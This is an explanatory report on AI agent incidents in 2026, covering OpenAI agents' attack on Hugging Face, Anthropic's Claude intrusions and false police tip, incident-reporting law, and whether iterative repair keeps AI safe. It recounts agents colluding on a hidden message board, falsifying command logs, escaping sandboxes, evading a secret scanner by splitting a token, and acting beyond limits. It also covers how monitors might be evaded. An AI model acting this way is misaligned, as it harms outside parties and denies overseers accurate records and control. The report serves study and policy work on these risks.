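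The evidence improved with each visit. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the last visit it added every transcript that a simple search linked to the message board, bringing the total to about 1,300. The researchers tested this collection by picking 100 messages at random and looking for the agent that had written each one. They estimated that the agents in their collection accounted for well over 95 per cent of the board's activity. On that visit they also learned that "PHASEONE", a word that appeared throughout the messages, was the name of the agent that assigned much of the work. They had previously taken it for a stage of a project.

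Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (words or parts of words), so nobody could read them all. The researchers had agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, and these agents produced more than a thousand pages of analysis. The agents made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time and tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent they were reading about. GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack. The researchers noticed no lies in its analysis but were not confident they would have caught any.

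The records themselves were not entirely reliable. In at least 96 transcripts, an agent had made the record show a different command from the one it ran. All the examples that Wijk and colleagues found were small tests, and subtler ones would have been harder to spot. OpenAI states that no attempt of this kind that it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. The two reports may be referring to different logs, but neither makes this clear. Crash investigators have to allow for damaged flight recorders, but investigators of AI agents also have to allow for records that the agent itself has changed.

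### What the inquiries left open

Critics objected most strongly to the dates the investigation covered. An agent that took control of the software server on 26 June had already found a message board, so the agents had begun cooperating before the period the outside researchers could study. Critics argued that the researchers should have demanded the earlier records and withdrawn if OpenAI refused. The researchers replied that root causes were outside the agreed scope. That is accurate, but it leaves OpenAI as the only source on how the behaviour developed. If the researchers had withdrawn, the public would have had only OpenAI's account of the motive as well, so the limited investigation was better than none.

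Neither report establishes whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or how much each cause contributed. Impossible tasks, long running times, a shared server and a model trained to persist were all present, and nobody has published a test that removes them one at a time.

The journalist Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that OpenAI's report omits the instructions it gave the agents. The outside report describes them in part, finding that they clearly told agents to use only the specified weakness and warned that other approaches would fail. Forlini also found OpenAI's report less technical than the one Hugging Face had published on 29 July, which included code and evidence from its systems.

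### OpenAI's plan of action

OpenAI divides its repairs into security, monitoring, alignment and incident response. Alignment here means training a model to behave as its developer intends.

OpenAI now requires high-risk code from models to run in stronger sandboxes with two separate layers of network control. It has also barred these agents from reaching the internet, even through another service. The plan assumes that agents will break through some layer and relies on the others to stop them. It addresses the class of fault, while the July rebuild addressed two or three known openings. However, the layers must be independent, because several protections can fail together, as the credentials that agents took on 19 July show.

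OpenAI is extending a monitoring system in which a program reads an agent's written reasoning and actions and alerts staff to suspicious behaviour. The most serious alerts go to someone on duty at any hour. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that such an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This rule would probably have stopped the run of 27 June. It also requires staff to show that continuing is safe, which reverses the burden of proof as the Columbia investigators had wanted NASA to do.

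OpenAI claims that its current monitor would have caught the first relevant activity more than a day before the break-in. But OpenAI had used lessons from the incident to improve its search for such behaviour, so the claim has the same weakness as Uber's simulation of the Tempe crash. False alarms could also overwhelm staff. If 20,000 agents are running and the monitor wrongly flags one in 200, staff must clear 100 false alarms. A monitor that reads one agent at a time may miss a plan that many agents share if each agent's part looks harmless.

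The alignment work includes penalising unauthorised actions during training and setting thresholds at which staff must intervene. This is difficult because persistence is useful and customers sometimes want an unexpected shortcut. A model trained to give up too easily would be worse in a different way. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that the instructions and software its products normally use, both of which the July agents lacked, cut the tendency to attack outside systems more than a hundredfold.

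The fourth part gives named people the authority to stop a test, isolate a system and approve a restart. It deals most directly with the decision of 27 June. Several of the promised tools, including one that would stop a test automatically if nobody answered an alert, were still in development in August. OpenAI's own safety committees reviewed the plan, but no outside body has published an assessment of whether it works.

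### Anthropic's four intrusions

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to look for similar cases. On 23 July Anthropic stopped its hacking evaluations and began a review. A week later it announced that its Claude models had broken into three organisations' real systems during tests. The review covered 141,000 test runs, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026).

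Anthropic's instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the internet was available because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company running the tests. Claude therefore reached real systems without escaping the sandbox. It found them while searching for its target and treated them as part of the exercise. A small program that tried to open an outside web page from inside the sandbox before each run would have exposed the fault in seconds.

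The first review missed a fourth case, which Anthropic found only in August: an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had also entered outside systems in January. Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts to find all four cases, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. All four happened in tests by the same partner, so one fault in how the two companies worked together caused every case.

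A false statement about the internet does not fully excuse the models. Anthropic later found that Claude tended to dismiss or misread evidence that it was on the real internet, and that it was willing to take harmful actions in narrow pursuit of a task. Connecting the sandbox correctly would have prevented these intrusions, but the same faults could cause harm wherever an agent has legitimate internet access.

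Anthropic also asked METR to investigate. Their agreement runs for eight weeks and they can extend it. It gives METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets employees share confidential information. These terms are much better than those at OpenAI, which allowed six days, although Anthropic still granted them voluntarily.

### A false tip to the police

On 9 October Anthropic disclosed a further group of cases, which it considered less serious. In one, a model ran commands on a university's server after an analysis tool there returned an error. In another, an agent could not open a practice copy of a government form, so it submitted the form on the real website. NDTV Profit reports that Claude also sent 20 incomplete visa applications to the US State Department, which did not process them.

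The case that drew the most attention involved a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which was assigned to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July it reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder. It used the tip form to submit a claim that it remembered someone "matching the description" near the scene, although the page contained no description of a suspect. The website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to the police, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website*.

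Anthropic had forbidden the model to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or do anything destructive, but not to send forms. The model therefore broke no written rule by sending them, and the fault lay largely in the instructions. A list of forbidden actions fails whenever its author forgets one. A safe default would have let the model read pages but blocked it from sending anything to them.

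Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, and told the police on 7 October, according to the police dates in 24 Chasa's *Изкуствен интелект подаде фалшив сигнал за убийство* (2026). The delay shows that a harmless-looking action is much harder to find than a break-in. Sending a web form sets off no security alarm, and Anthropic's first searches had concentrated on hacking tests that were supposed to have no internet connection. A false tip that reached detectives could have wasted their time or cast suspicion on an innocent person for more than two months before anyone at Anthropic knew about it.

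Anthropic described most of the October cases as "persistence", meaning that Claude worked around an obstacle when it should have stopped. The company is changing its training to make this less likely. The White House responded the same day by announcing that AI companies must notify the parties their models affect.

### Stopping and restarting

OpenAI blocked ExploitGym on 20 July. On 23 July staff reported that they had shut down all work using the research model's family. On 25 July OpenAI halted all training and use of the research model and models derived from it. On 29 July, despite the reported shutdown, staff found and stopped another version from the family. OpenAI restarts work case by case, subject to network limits, monitoring and review. Less risky hacking tests do not resume automatically.

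Anthropic paused external hacking evaluations and some higher-risk training for several weeks. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes the new conditions it set for resuming the evaluations. By default, they must run in a hardened sandbox without internet access, and the only outside connection allowed is to the model. The conditions apply to both partners and Anthropic's own staff. A partner can check them before a test begins, whereas nobody could have listed every route out of OpenAI's server in advance.

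These conditions covered hacking tests, but the October cases came largely from other kinds of work. Anthropic then decided to cut internet access for all its internal evaluations until it had confirmed that its safeguards and monitoring worked, according to ITmedia's *「警察に虚偽情報を送信」 Claudeが“軽微な違反”をやりたい放題* (2026). NDTV Profit describes a narrower step, in which Anthropic restricted some types of access. Under either account, Anthropic itself decides when the safeguards are good enough, as OpenAI did when it restarted its tests on 7 July, whereas the FAA made that decision for Boeing's 737 MAX.

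## Rules for reporting and investigating AI incidents

Much of what the public knows about the AI agent incidents of 2026 comes from companies that chose what to publish. Airlines have less choice, because countries agreed decades ago which events need an investigation and who carries it out. For AI, volunteers began collecting reports of failures before most governments did, and the main legal duties in Europe and the United States date from 2025 or later.

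### The AI Incident Database

The best-known collection is the AI Incident Database. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) recalls that he began building it in late 2018 because companies were repeating one another's mistakes and nobody was recording them. Anyone can submit a case, usually with a link to a press report, and editors decide whether to add it.

A collection like this can show that a kind of failure has happened. A team designing traffic cameras, for example, could learn that an earlier system read the text on a pedestrian's shirt as a number plate, and test for the same mistake. McGregor says the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, built its common framework for reporting AI incidents partly on the database's work.

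Press reports are much weaker evidence of how often AI fails. In *AI incident reporting*, a policy paper for a British think tank, Shaffer Shane writes that news outlets had recorded more than 10,000 safety incidents since 2014. Nobody knows how many times people used AI systems in those years, so the total does not give a failure rate. It can also rise simply because journalists take more interest in AI.

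Press reports rarely establish causes because journalists seldom have the system's logs. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) finds that independent databases often lack the information engineers need to learn from a case. Most of the top contributors to the AI Incident Database come from civil society, not from the companies that hold the evidence. Newspapers could not have reported the false tip to the Philadelphia police as an AI incident before Anthropic found it in its own records.

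McGregor had hoped that companies and governments would contribute cases, but they mostly have not. He blames the law of damages, because a company that writes down how its product hurt someone may have to hand that document to the injured person's lawyers. In March 2026 a US jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, with about 2,000 similar lawsuits pending. He advises governments to start by collecting reports of security flaws, which he argues is politically easier than collecting reports that could expose powerful companies to lawsuits.

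### What the law requires

Wei and Heim compared reporting in nine industries, including nuclear power, railways and pesticides, and found that eight did not rely on independent databases alone. By November 2025 they counted only four jurisdictions with reporting duties specific to general-purpose AI: China, the European Union, California and South Korea. New York's governor signed that state's reporting law the next month.

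The European and American duties in this table fall on developers of the most capable general-purpose models.

| | EU AI Act and code of practice | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| What developers must report | Death or serious harm to health, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights, serious harm to property or the environment | Harm from a catastrophic risk; loss of control, or theft of or tampering with a model's weights, that causes death or injury; deception of the developer that materially raises catastrophic risk | Largely the same events as in California |
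| To whom | The European Commission's AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities | The Governor's Office of Emergency Services | The Department of Financial Services |
| How fast | "Without undue delay" under the Act; under the code, 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for serious cybersecurity breaches, 10 for deaths, 15 for other serious harm | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
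| Near misses | Not by themselves | No, apart from some deception | No, apart from some deception |
| Testing and internal use | The code covers a model's whole life cycle | Yes, if the event meets the definition | Yes, if the event meets the definition |
| In force | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

The EU code is voluntary, but developers that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the Act. A separate article of the Act covers high-risk systems, such as programs that sort job applicants, and Wei and Heim consider its definition of an incident somewhat ambiguous.

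New York and California both define a catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than a billion dollars in damage. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) identifies the 72-hour reporting deadline as a marked difference from California's law.

A Californian report needs to give only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of a model, and does not have to state the cause, according to the section of the state code that Counsel Stack reproduces. State officials may pass the report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other agencies, but it is exempt from California's public records law, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains. From 2027 the Office of Emergency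 Services must publish an anonymised summary each year.

California's 15 days start when the company discovers the incident, so the deadline doesn't limit how long detection can take. If the law had covered the Philadelphia tip, Anthropic could have met the deadline despite taking 72 days to find the tip. Other companies have been slow too. OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after its agents breached a government system there, and Google took about four months to confirm a breach by its Gemini model, according to TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by a co-founder of a security company.

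Developers worry more about deadlines that are too short. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) warns against timelines that leave no room for thorough analysis. The forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Wei and Heim suggest a workable answer, which is to require a brief first report and let the company add its findings later. New York lets developers amend their reports this way.

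The forum's members have also agreed to share information with each other about exploitable flaws, outside threats and dangerous capabilities. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for stricter AI safety, found it unclear how they use this agreement.

### The Hugging Face attack under these rules

The attack of July 2026 was the first large test of these laws. California officials said it did not meet the state's reporting threshold, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief by Zaheed Kara for the research organisation GovAI.

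The wording of the law supports the officials on most points. Nobody died or was injured in the attack, and loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. Neither OpenAI nor the outside investigators described damage anywhere near a billion dollars.

It is harder to tell whether the clause on deception applied. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, unless the developer was running a test to provoke that behaviour. OpenAI was testing hacking, not deception, and some agents had falsified the records of their commands. But the deception must also show a materially greater risk of catastrophe, and the examples investigators found were small. New York's clause has the same wording, so the state's shorter deadline would probably have made no difference.

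Compulsory reporting usually has a high threshold, which leaves out most of the evidence. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, fewer than 1 per cent of reported incidents caused major harm, 18 per cent minor or temporary harm, and 82 per cent none. If AI incidents follow a similar pattern, a law that covers only deaths or catastrophes will miss nearly all of them.

OpenAI did notify the EU authorities. But GovAI points out that the EU's rules do not require an outside investigation or oblige developers to share what they learn with the rest of the industry.

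### The federal practices of October 2026

On 16 October 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), National Security Agency (NSA) and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*. "Super intelligence" in the title means AI in general. ExecutiveGov reports that a recent executive order tells federal agencies to write "super intelligence", or SI, instead of "artificial intelligence" in official communications.

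The agencies wrote mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision. The examples below draw partly on a summary in the National Law Review.

| Stage | Practices | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Technical controls<br>2. Readiness of staff and organisation | Give agents only the access they need; use each computing environment once; hold drills |
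| Detect | 3. Monitoring for unexpected activity<br>4. Testing and protecting the monitors | Plant decoys that raise an alarm if an agent leaves its permitted area; keep agents away from the logs |
| Respond | 5. Collecting and analysing evidence<br>6. Stopping the activity | Preserve weights, logs and blocked actions; pause similar agents; cancel credentials |
| Recover | 7. Verifying containment before a restart | Replay the incident against the new controls; record the remaining risk and the decision to accept it |
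| Report | 8. Working with affected parties<br>9. Notifying government<br>10. Informing the public | Tell everyone whose systems the agents used, even if they were not the final target |

Several practices the agencies recommend relate closely to what went wrong at OpenAI. They recommend limiting communication between agents to intended channels, which the message board on the software server bypassed. They want senior leaders to be satisfied with the risk before a test starts or resumes. They also want investigators to check their findings with models from a different family, which would reduce the risk that Wijk and colleagues took by relying on GPT-5.6 Sol.

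Replaying an incident is a limited check because it tests only the route that agents have already used. OpenAI's tests of its rebuilt server in July had the same limit. If a developer trains a model simply by penalising it each time a monitor catches it misbehaving, the model may learn to avoid the monitor. The agencies therefore ask for repairs that neither reinforce the original behaviour nor make later misbehaviour harder to detect.

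All ten practices are voluntary, but CyberScoop's *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (2026) calls them the government's most detailed guidance on securing test environments. The National Law Review expects them to become a benchmark for whether a company took reasonable care, in which case the threat of lawsuits could pressure companies to follow them.

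### What counts as a control incident

The agencies' definition of a control incident covers significant uninstructed actions that breach limits meant to define the task or keep humans in charge, even if they affect nobody outside the company. These limits can be implicit, which matters for the Philadelphia tip because Anthropic had not explicitly forbidden the model to send forms. An AI system is the source of a control incident, rather than the target, as a computer system is in an ordinary cybersecurity incident. The agent need not hack anything and might instead move machinery or make an unauthorised payment.

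A control near miss is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but did not become one. If someone had noticed that Anthropic's test environment was connected to the internet before Claude used the connection, that would have been a near miss. OpenAI's agents had gone further by 26 May, when they reached the internet against their operator's rules. The agencies' definition would have covered that event, which came seven weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face.

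The word "uninstructed" excludes actions that an adversary directs. If an attacker hides a command in a web page and an agent obeys it, the agencies treat the action as instructed, and not as the primary cause of a control incident. This distinction helps developers choose a fix. They can respond to hidden commands by filtering what agents read, but they have to change the model or its surroundings when an agent exceeds its limits unprompted.

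The exclusion also leaves a gap in the definition. TechRadar's contributor objects that the victim of a hijacked agent suffers the same harm. When a company first has to decide whether to report, it may not know whether hidden text influenced the agent. Experience with data breaches suggests that companies use such gaps. Some US states exempted encrypted data from their notification laws, and companies there did not report breaches even when thieves had also taken the decryption key. Complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1 per cent in states that closed the loophole, according to research that Wei and Heim cite.

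### The White House demand and later steps

On 9 October, a week before the agencies published their practices, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force took a harder line, saying that AI developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and act quickly to remedy any harm. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, reports that the force then put Emil Michael, an under secretary of war, in charge of designing a process for companies to report breaches, hacks and other incidents. Hoefer cites no statute or penalty behind the demand, so it seems to rely on the government's influence over the companies.

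In November NIST published a report on a workshop it held in May. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants warned that an AI system may behave differently when investigators repeat the same conditions, which makes an incident hard to reproduce. NIST plans to revise its standard guide to handling computer security incidents, possibly with one part on attacks involving AI systems and another on misuse and malfunction. MeriTalk notes that NIST set no deadlines. A bill introduced in Congress in June, H.R. 9333, would define the terms and create a path to federal incident reporting.

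Federal guidance may also affect state law. New York's new oversight office can accept federal laws or guidance as an alternative standard for incident reporting, according to the law firm Davis Polk. If the office accepted guidance as loose as the October practices, developers could follow that voluntary guidance instead of the state's legal reporting requirements.

### GovAI's recommendations

GovAI published its recommendations before the federal practices, and they go further because they would be compulsory:

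1. Require companies to report near misses.
2. Cover incidents that models cause during training, testing and internal use.
3. Require independent investigation of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
4. Make it possible to establish more reliably which agent took an action.
5. Specify what data developers must preserve.
6. Try out safe harbours that encourage early, candid reports.
7. Require developers to plan repairs, check that they carry them out, and share the lessons across the industry.

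The July attack shows why attribution matters, since OpenAI did not recognise the intrusion as its own agents' work until four days after Hugging Face announced it.

Compulsory reporting of near misses is harder to put into practice. Wei and Heim cite an estimate of up to 300 near misses for every harmful event. At that ratio, 15 harmful events would bring up to 4,500 reports, far more than a small team could investigate. A regulator would have to rank reports by severity, but the federal agencies list severity scores as future work. If the categories are vague, companies can also argue that an incident falls outside them. When NHTSA did not make clear which safety-defect documents carmakers had to hand over, some denied that a problem concerned safety, and one later recalled cars for that same problem.

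### The case for independent investigators

GovAI's third recommendation resembles a proposal that the safety researcher Carl Macrae made five years earlier. *From Blade Runners to Tin Kickers* (Macrae, 2021) contrasts two ways of responding when AI goes wrong. The title refers to the police in the film *Blade Runner*, who hunt down and destroy rogue androids, and to air crash investigators, nicknamed "tin kickers", who pick through wreckage.

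The first approach removes the faulty individual, punishes a breach of the rules and keeps the process secret. Crash investigators instead look for causes throughout the system, including among its regulators. They ask why an action made sense to the person who took it, involve everyone concerned, and keep control of their own findings. Macrae argues that investigators should assign no blame. The July attack supports his main point, because deleting OpenAI's research model would have removed one dangerous product but not explained why staff let the test of 27 June continue.

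Macrae's examples also show that a company can ignore an investigator's recommendations. The NTSB already investigates crashes involving automated cars, but Tesla did not acknowledge the agency's recommendations after a fatal crash in 2016. No federal agency licenses AI models the way the FAA certifies aircraft, so an American AI investigator would often have to address its recommendations to the company it had investigated.

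Shaffer Shane's paper proposed instead that the British government investigate the root causes of major AI incidents, according to ITPro's *Concern over AI harms prompts calls for UK incident reporting system*. A government department could act on its own findings, but if it also promotes the AI industry, it would have a conflict of interest like the Atomic Energy Commission's. The October practices recommend that companies work with independent auditors, but each company would still choose its auditor and agree the terms.

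### The safe-harbour dispute

A safe harbour would protect a company that reports an incident promptly and honestly, either by reducing its penalties or by keeping its report out of court. Hoefer explains that such protection is attractive because a candid report, which sets out what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew, helps the next developer but could also help a plaintiff or prosecutor. Companies that fear lawsuits may deliberately keep fewer records, according to research that Wei and Heim cite. In a survey of health care providers, 72 per cent of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the law protected the reports from disclosure in lawsuits. The survey measured the intentions of individual doctors, so it is weak evidence about companies.

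A simple calculation shows what a safe harbour has to achieve. A company that cared only about money would report an incident if:

s × L < q × (L + P)

L is the cost of the incident if it becomes known, s is the share of that cost that remains under the safe harbour, q is the chance that a hidden incident comes out, and P is the extra penalty for hiding it. Suppose the incident would cost $10 million, the chance of exposure is one in five, and the penalty is $1 million, the most California can impose for one violation. Hiding the incident then costs $2.2 million on average, while reporting it without the safe harbour costs $10 million.

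A legislature could make reporting the cheaper choice by cutting the company's liability below 22 per cent, raising the penalty above $40 million or raising the chance of exposure above 91 per cent. Only the first measure takes compensation away from victims. GovAI's proposals on attribution and preserved data would raise the chance of exposure.

Real companies have other motives as well. Anthropic searched for its own intrusions and disclosed them without a safe harbour. OpenAI did too, although Hugging Face had already announced the break-in, so silence would have been risky.

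Critics of safe harbours fear that protecting candid reports would weaken deterrence and public accountability. After US states required companies to report data breaches to the attorney general, complaints of identity theft fell by an average of 10.1 per cent. Wei and Heim suggest that fear of the consequences may have made companies more careful. Manufacturers have also used confidential settlements to hide product defects, whereas the lawsuits over the DC-10 made Applegate's warning public. California already keeps incident reports from the public, and if victims could not use them either, a company could report an incident to the state without being held accountable for it.

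Companies also have some protection already. The National Law Review advises them to run investigations under a lawyer's direction where appropriate, so that legal privilege can keep the results out of court. McGregor recommends that company lawyers turn incidents into engineering requirements without increasing liability. Both kinds of advice can make products safer, but neither requires companies to share what they learn with other developers or the public. A safe harbour could require this in return for protection.

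The aviation system that advocates cite is narrower than a safe harbour for AI companies would be, because it protects individuals and excludes accidents. It has also been hard to copy. NASA, which runs the aviation system, runs a similar one for American railways, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would be more willing, because they compete intensely and already withhold technical details about their models.

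A safe harbour is therefore easiest to justify for near misses, because no victim loses a claim. When an incident harms outsiders, the law could protect the company's analysis of causes but not its logs or internal messages, and the company would still have to notify victims. Such a rule could have covered the notes that OpenAI's agents left one another in May, but it would not have shielded OpenAI from claims over the break-in at Hugging Face.

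## Whether AI can be made safe by learning from failures

Reporting an AI incident helps only if developers can use what they learn to make the next model safer. AI companies mostly assume they can. They release a model, watch how it fails, repair it and release a better one, a cycle that OpenAI calls iterative deployment. Airliners became safer in much the same way. Some researchers think this cycle will stop working for AI, because a sufficiently capable model could fail in a way that leaves nobody able to repair it.

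### The case for learning from use

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* says the company once expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do most mental work as well as people can, to arrive in a single jump. In that case, developers could learn little about the dangerous system from earlier models, and the best they could do would be to practise caution. OpenAI did so in 2019, when it initially withheld GPT-2, an early language model, for fear of misuse. It now expects AI to improve in steps, with each system similar enough to the next that developers can learn from its failures.

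Early failures then let developers learn while the harm is small. OpenAI learned from a chatbot update that training on users' approval can reward flattery, and it withdrew the update within days. The same failure would have done far more harm in a system that governments relied on for advice.

Repairs can also spread faster than in aviation, where mechanics refit aircraft one at a time. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can replace every copy in about a day. It loses this advantage if it publishes the model's weights, because it cannot recall copies that other people have downloaded.

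Deploying a model also exposes faults that nobody predicted. OpenAI's *Language model safety and misuse*, which reviews two years of outside developers building on its models, reports that misuse often took forms other than those the company had feared most.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gives more detailed examples. Staff were trying out a model designed to work alone for very long periods. They told it to post some results only on Slack, an office chat service, but the instructions for the benchmark it was working on were to post them on GitHub, a public code site. The model spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox, then posted the results on GitHub. In another task, a scanner blocked the model for using a secret access token. The model split the token in two and joined the pieces while its program was running, so the scanner didn't detect it.

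OpenAI's tests had not revealed this behaviour. The company withdrew access, turned the failures into new tests and trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks. It also added a monitor that checks the whole sequence of actions, since each step can look harmless on its own. When OpenAI recreated some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more misbehaviour, and the company judged everything they missed to be minor. It then restored limited access.

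This is a good example of the hardening loop, though OpenAI is the only source for how well the repair worked. OpenAI published the account on 20 July 2026, the day it traced the Hugging Face attack to its own agents. It reported no serious evasion of the safeguards since staff had regained access. A developer can send a repair everywhere at once but has to decide to do so, and the agents in the attack lacked the protections that OpenAI's products normally have. OpenAI's report may therefore well be true despite the attack.

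### The first critical try

The best-known case against relying on trial and error comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI. Their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that people can repair an AI too weak to overpower them, but that the first AI strong enough to do so could stop them from repairing it. Its developers therefore have to succeed without having practised on anything equally dangerous. Yudkowsky calls this attempt the "first critical try".

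In *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, Yudkowsky compares making AI safe to launching a space probe, which nobody can go out and repair. NASA's Mars Observer left Earth in September 1992 and flew for 330 days, then lost contact three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. The best guess is that fuel and oxidiser vapours leaked past a valve during the flight and exploded when the engine restarted.

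Operators can send repairs to a system only while they can still communicate with it. In 1982, controllers sending new software to the Viking 1 lander on Mars accidentally overwrote the data it used to point its antenna, and they never regained contact. An AI's off switch would likewise be useless if the AI had disabled it.

NASA could still apply what it learned from Mars Observer to later probes, so Yudkowsky's comparison supports his conclusion only if an AI failure could be so large that nobody got another attempt. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher formerly at OpenAI, objects to a different part of the argument. In a passage that a reader quotes under Yudkowsky's essay, he accuses Yudkowsky of blurring the claim that developers must get alignment right on the first critical try with the claim that they can learn nothing about it from earlier failures. Christiano expects them to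 learn a lot from experiments and trial and error.

Christiano is right that the second claim does not follow from the first. Whether AI can be made safe by learning from failures depends on how much of the earlier learning still applies when the stakes become critical.

### Why earlier lessons may not carry over

Unlike a cracked aircraft part, a capable AI might behave differently during an inspection. If a model learns to recognise tests and behave well in them, its results will improve but it will not be safer. OpenAI's agents had already falsified some of their command records in July 2026, but the model that split the access token told its user that it was getting around the scanner. Developers can still learn from models that leave such traces, but they cannot count on later models to leave them.

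The faults may also change from one generation of models to the next. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, argues in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* that old precautions can stop working, or no longer match the threat, when a new model differs in an important way. He adds that anyone who waits for visible harm while AI is improving exponentially will respond too late. OpenAI accepts part of this, calling lessons from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for future ones. If a model became too risky to release widely, the company might limit it to trusted users, or release only tools the model had developed.

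Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, thinks developers also lack the understanding to tell which lessons still apply. He used to work at an engineering firm where his colleagues built equipment that had to work in extreme conditions. In *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*, he describes how they establish exactly what a device must do and in what conditions, then build a model that predicts its performance from the properties of its parts. Their tests produce many measurements to compare with the predictions. If a device passes a test but gives unexpected readings, the engineers have misunderstood something.

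His colleagues' equipment for the Parker Solar Probe worked the first time it entered the sun's outer atmosphere, where nobody could have tested it beforehand. This partly supports both sides. Engineers can succeed on a first try, but these engineers did so by understanding their device in detail.

Byrnes asks how anyone could write a comparable specification for an AI that founds and runs a company, since the AI's value would come from doing things nobody had thought of. A list of prohibitions would not solve the problem, because a capable AI could exploit gaps in the wording, and nobody knows how to guarantee that it will follow the spirit of the list. Byrnes concludes that developers need this kind of understanding anyway, but says he does not know how they could get it.

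He also doubts that gradual progress helps. Someone who fears that a nuclear bomb will ignite the atmosphere learns nothing useful by first testing bombs a tenth and then a fifth as powerful. *Nuclear physics of Alex Zhao’s comment* recounts how physicists at Los Alamos dealt with that fear by calculation and in 1946 published their reasons for rejecting it.

In *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, an online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar point about the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942. The physicists correctly predicted that radioactivity in the pile would rise 16,000-fold. They could also calculate that the safety margin was narrow, because the reaction would run away if it went about 0.65 per cent past the point where it sustains itself. People who added uranium just to see what happened could have crossed that margin in one small step. AI developers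 have no comparable theory of when a model becomes dangerous.

A commenter on Byrnes's post suggests aiming lower, for example by making a model resist certain hacking attempts 99.99 per cent of the time. Byrnes replies that a car can be that reliable on a warm, dry indoor track and still fail at high speed in cold rain. Another commenter suggests that if 99.9 per cent of the AIs in a data centre behave well, developers could use them to control the rest. But copies of one model do not fail independently, and in the July attack more than half of the agents on the message board joined in.

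### How fast the danger would have to fall

A simple calculation shows where the two sides disagree. Suppose that each new generation of AI has some chance of causing an event from which nobody can recover. If that chance is p₁ for the first generation, p₂ for the second and so on, the chance of at least one such event in 20 generations is:

1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − p₂₀)

Every row below starts with a chance of 1 per cent. The numbers are only illustrative, because nobody has measured the real ones.

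| Change in each new generation | Chance in the 20th generation | Total chance over 20 generations |
|---|---|---|
| Falls by half | 1 in 52 million | 2% |
| Falls by a tenth | 0.14% | 8% |
| Stays the same | 1% | 18% |
| Rises by a tenth | 6% | 44% |

Supporters of iteration dispute the assumption that the chance of a large failure stays the same in each generation, because they expect repairs after small failures to make large ones less likely too. Even if the chance halves with each generation, about half of the total risk comes from the first one, before any repairs.

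Critics dispute that repairs reduce this particular chance. Developers repair failures that people have seen and survived, while an unrecoverable event might come from a fault that appears only in a more capable model. The bottom row shows a case where new abilities add danger faster than repairs remove it. Yudkowsky and Soares would also reject the starting figure as too low, because they think building a superhuman AI with anything like current methods would almost certainly end in disaster. People who consider such a disaster far-fetched would say the figure is too high.

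Engineers would learn the size of the risk from experience very slowly. If the chance of disaster were the same for each generation and 20 generations passed without one, they could be 95 per cent confident only that the chance was below about 14 per cent per generation. The halving in the top row would be even harder to confirm, since no practical test could show that a model's chance of causing a catastrophe is as low as one in 52 million.

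### Borrowing from aviation

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, compare AI with the safety-critical software they have worked on for decades. Engineers of aircraft controls describe the environment the system will work in, decide what it must do, look for hazards, and set safety requirements. They check that these requirements deal with every hazard, then design the system and verify that it meets them. Finally, they set out the whole argument for the system's safety in a document called an assurance case.

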